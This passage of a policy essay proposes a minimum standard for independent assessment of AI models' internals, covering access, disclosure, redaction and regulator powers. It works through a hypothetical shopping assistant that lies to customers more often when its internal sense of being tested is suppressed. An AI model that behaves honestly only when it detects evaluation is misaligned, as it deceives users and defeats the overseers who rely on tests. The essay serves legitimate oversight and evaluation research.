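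A tie of this sort doesn't show that a finding is wrong, and banning everyone who has one would exclude much of a small profession. American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer discuss a medical guideline but not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. This compromise would transfer well to AI assessments. An engineer who left a developer last year could build the tests while someone else signed the conclusions.

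### A candidate floor

The minimum below combines the useful parts of these proposals with the evidence on access and with powers that some regulators already have. No organisation has proposed it in this form.

The minimum would apply to developers of any size who publicly make a safety claim that the model's outputs alone cannot confirm or refute. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, would also have to answer a short official list of questions, such as whether the model's good behaviour depends on recognising when it is being tested. Without that list, a large developer could avoid every duty by making no claims.

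| Duty | Trigger | Evidence of compliance | Permitted exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the public what internal examination took place, who did it, what ties and access they had, and what the developer refused | Release of a covered model, or a claim about any model that outputs cannot settle | A dated notice that the assessor confirms | The notice may give only the type of a refused item if naming it would weaken a safeguard |
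| Give assessors the least access that can answer the question | A claim or listed question that outputs cannot settle | The assessor's written request and the access log | A safer method that answers the same question |
| Give them enough time and computing power | The start of the assessment | A log of working days and computing power | Fewer than 20 business days, if the assessor agrees in writing |
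| Leave the conclusions to them | Any finding, favourable or not | The contract's publication terms, attached to the report | Time-limited redaction to protect trade secrets, customers, privacy, security or public safety |
| Let the regulator have the unredacted report | The end of the assessment | The assessor sends it to the regulator and developer on the same day | The assessor may mask customers' personal data |
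| Open the model further on the regulator's order | An unconvincing refusal, a disputed finding, a serious incident or random selection | The order and a record of the access that followed | A prompt appeal, or a less risky method that the regulator accepts |

If nobody examined the model's internals, the notice would include a sentence disclosing that. Otherwise, it would need enough detail for readers to judge the work. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators provide enough information for readers to assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, for other evaluators to replicate it.

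Leaving conclusions to the assessor is realistic because assessors already draw their own. In May 2026, METR published its view that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought showed little about the overall risk (METR, 2026).

Draft EU rules, on which the Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April, offer a model for the last duty. They would specify that the "appropriate technical means" in Article 92 include the weights, the machines that host the model, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This wording would spare a regulator a long argument about what "appropriate" allows.

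### A claim that a model does not deceive users

Suppose a company, Ostrel, trains a large model to work as a shopping assistant and announces that it "does not deceive users". That claim is too broad to test, so Ostrel and its assessor first have to agree to narrow it to whether the model tells shoppers things about a product that it internally represents as false, and whether it does so more often when it doesn't represent the conversation as a test.

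Outputs can answer the first part. The assessor writes 4,000 conversations in which a lie would help make a sale, for example by calling a coat waterproof. She uses only facts that the model reliably gets right when nobody is buying anything. Suppose it never lies. If the true rate of lying in such conversations were p, the chance of seeing no lies would be

(1 − p)^4000,

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.00075. The assessor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.075 per cent, or about 1 in 1,300, at least in conversations like hers.

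The second part needs internals. Her conversations might look like tests, so she wants to suppress the model's internal representation of being tested and run them again. A common method starts by averaging the activations at one layer over obvious tests and over real customer conversations. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. If v̂ is that direction scaled to length 1, the model then runs with each activation list a replaced by

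a′ = a − (a · v̂) v̂,

which removes the part of a that lies along v.

This determines the least access she needs: the version of the model that customers will use, its standing instructions, its chain of thought, and an interface that can calculate a direction at a chosen layer and suppress it. Ostrel can run the calculation on its own servers, so no activations have to leave them. She doesn't need gradients, the training data or a copy of the weights. She still asks for the data used to train the model in honesty, which would help explain whatever she finds, but Ostrel refuses because the data are a trade secret. Ostrel is allowed to refuse because she can answer the question without the data, but the refusal goes in the public notice.

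She works for 20 business days, after which her account expires. Ostrel screens her, limits how much data the interface can return, and records every operation. She keeps a copy of the log, and her contract forbids Ostrel to train on her conversations or read her notes. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that too much control over an assessor's notes or records could damage the assessor's independence or make people doubt it.

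With the representation suppressed, the model lies in 60 of the 4,000 conversations, or 1.5 per cent. To check whether suppressing any direction would have this effect, the assessor repeats the experiment with an unrelated one, which separates conversations about coats from conversations about shoes. The model lies once. She concludes that the evidence does not support Ostrel's claim, because some of the model's honesty seems to depend on recognising a test.

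She can't say that 1.5 per cent of real shoppers hear lies, because suppressing the direction may have changed something else about the model, and her conversations may not resemble real ones. A researcher at Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results like these beyond the settings in which assessors test a model. The regulator could then order Ostrel to let her search past customer conversations for the same kind of lie.

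Ostrel and the regulator receive the full report on the same day. Ostrel asks for three redactions in the public version. The first is the name of a shop that supplied customer conversations, and the assessor agrees. The second is the layer number and the details of the direction, because somebody could use them to train a model that hides the signal. The assessor agrees to withhold these for a year. The third is the figure of 60 lies, which Ostrel calls commercially sensitive.

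She objects to the last redaction because the figure would embarrass Ostrel but wouldn't show a competitor how to build anything. Until the regulator decides, the public version has a marked gap in place of the figure and a statement from the assessor that her main conclusion depends on it. Ten working days later, an official who has read the full report rejects the redaction. Ostrel publishes the figure and has to withdraw or reword its claim.

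### A harder redaction

Real disputes may not have such an obvious answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

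Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. His argument concerns public safety as well as commercial secrecy, and the candidate floor permits redaction on both grounds. A regulator might well have sided with Anthropic, leaving the public no better informed.

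METR compared the public and private versions of a risk report Anthropic issued in August and said that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A regulator who had only the public version would have underestimated that acceleration.

A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that an earlier Anthropic report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. METR did not review whether Anthropic should have left this material out. For a report in 2025, by contrast, METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts. The floor's redaction rule should therefore cover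 any unpublished evidence a report relies on, including evidence that never appeared in a draft.

### A small developer and an open-weight release

Suppose a company with 12 employees fine-tunes a published model into a tutor and advertises that the tutor "never deceives students". The company is far below the computing threshold, so the official list of questions does not apply, but its claim still makes it subject to the minimum requirements. The easiest solution is to claim less. If the company ran 2,000 test conversations and found no lies, it could say so, and add that the rate of lying in similar conversations is probably below 0.15 per cent. The model's outputs are enough to support that claim, so the company would not need an outside assessor.

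If the company wants to keep the broader slogan, it can have an assessor examine the tutor on rented machines, since it has a copy of the weights. A company that built its tutor on a closed model accessed through an interface could not arrange this, because it does not control the internals. It would have to limit its claim or ask the base model's developer for an existing finding. Perault's principle, that downstream developers should disclose only what they know, works well here. If the tutor caused a serious incident, the regulator could still order an examination, whatever the company's size.

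When a developer releases a model's weights openly, it has no reason to argue about access to activations, and redacting a layer number is pointless because anyone could rediscover it. But the developer can't reverse the release, so an examination that finishes a week later comes too late. For a covered model, the 20 business days should therefore end before the weights are published.

The notice should include a cryptographic fingerprint of the file that the assessor examined, so that users can check they have downloaded the same one. The developer would still have to disclose information that the weights don't contain, such as whether training penalised anything the model wrote in its chain of thought. It would also need separate evidence for any claims it makes about an online version of the model.

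### The three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that laws on training data often fail in three ways: the disclosures don't match the law's aims, nobody can check them, or they change nothing. The paper is about data, so we should examine each failure separately before applying it to model internals.

Shen and colleagues call the first a specification gap. People can learn from an AB 2013 summary whether a model's training data include personal information, but someone who wants to know whether her own blog is in the data would need a way to submit it and get a yes or no. Disclosures about internals can easily have the same gap. "Independent experts examined the model's activations" could be true even if the experts looked only briefly and for the wrong thing. The floor avoids this by starting with a question and then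 determining what access is needed to answer it, though it depends on officials choosing good questions for their list.

A workable minimum should also be precise. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), compared 100 transparency indicators with six government policies and found that 57 of the indicators were in none of the policies. As an example of what a precise rule can reveal, they note that when the EU required platforms to report their moderators by language, X reported over 2,000 whose primary language was English and at most two for Bulgarian. A general duty to describe its moderation would probably not have revealed this.

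The analogy is weakest for the second failure, the enforcement gap. A finished model is a poor record of its training data. Shen and colleagues explain that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, and no query can reveal whether the people in the data gave consent. Claims about internals are easier to check because the evidence is still in the model. A second assessor with the same model version and access can suppress the same direction and count the lies again.

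But a second assessor can only repeat examinations she knows about. Shen and colleagues consider it much harder to check that a developer disclosed all the data it used than to check that it really used the data it disclosed. A developer could similarly run five internal examinations and report only the two with good results, and a notice signed by an outside assessor would not reveal the other three. Anthropic's ban on lying about compliance would help here by extending existing whistleblower protections to an employee who reported the omission, but only if the floor required developers to list the internal examinations they carried out themselves.

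The third failure that Shen and colleagues describe is an impact gap, in which the developer discloses everything the law requires and nothing improves. They cite Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who found that most people consider the many compulsory disclosures neither comprehensible nor useful. The public notice has this problem, since few shoppers will read that an assessor suppressed a direction at one layer. The gap matters less for the regulator's copy, because the regulator has staff to read it and can order further steps.

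Even so, the floor would require Ostrel to change only its advertising, not its model. Ostrel could delete "does not deceive users" from its website and go on selling an assistant that lies when it doesn't detect signs of a test. To prevent that, a legislature would have to make the deception itself unlawful, through a safety rule or consumer-protection law. The floor would supply evidence for enforcing that law.

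### When the minimum becomes a maximum

Once a law promises assessors 20 business days, a developer may offer only 20. Apollo negotiated four months with OpenAI in 2026, but OpenAI might tell a future assessor that it already gives everything the law requires. A legal minimum below the best current practice could therefore leave some assessors worse off.

They might not keep their better terms even without a law. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline after 2021 in new voluntary transparency reports from social media companies. X stopped updating its transparency page, and the detailed figures on its moderators came from a compulsory report.

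The public notice offers some protection because it lists everything the developer refused, including requests beyond the minimum. A reader could see that one company had granted six months and another had stopped at 20 days. The law should also state that the minimum does not limit what assessors may request, and the regulator should review the minimum every year. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* identifies unforeseen needs as a problem for any agreement written before the work begins, and these measures would leave room for them.

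A stricter option is a ratchet, under which a developer could not give an assessor less access than it gave the last one for a similar question. This would prevent backsliding but also discourage experimentation. A company considering activation access for the first time might decide against it, knowing that it could never withdraw that access.

### Access that nobody can use

Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of AI safety institutes. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, and its staff co-authored the report. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and no published record shows Kenya running any of the models. Adan and colleagues note that this doesn't prove Kenya couldn't have repeated the tests itself.

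Across the cases, evaluators who designed a test but did not control the resources it ran on had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, since Adan and colleagues count the ability to continue without a provider's permission as part of independence. But it is also a practical problem, because a provider can withdraw free computing credits, which is why they treat such credits as only partial control. The minimum should therefore fix the assessor's computing budget at the start and prevent the developer from cutting it until the assessor has published her report.

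Ostrel's assessor would need little computing power. At 2,000 tokens per conversation, running all 4,000 under the three conditions would take 24 million tokens, or ten times that if she had to debug and repeat everything. But even a modest bill can prevent a small organisation without a grant from doing the work. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5 per cent of Africa's AI specialists have adequate computing resources.

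Skill is harder to provide than computing power. A team that had never suppressed a direction before might spend most of its 20 days getting the experiment to work, then report that it found nothing. The notice should therefore cover the team's experience with the method and whether the team first tried it on a model with a known fault. A failure to find a lie in Ostrel's model means very little if the same test can't find one that somebody planted.

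The regulator needs the same skills to judge the report or order a deeper examination. If it has no analysts of its own, it could appoint outside experts, as the European Commission can under Article 92, but it should not appoint the team whose work it is checking.
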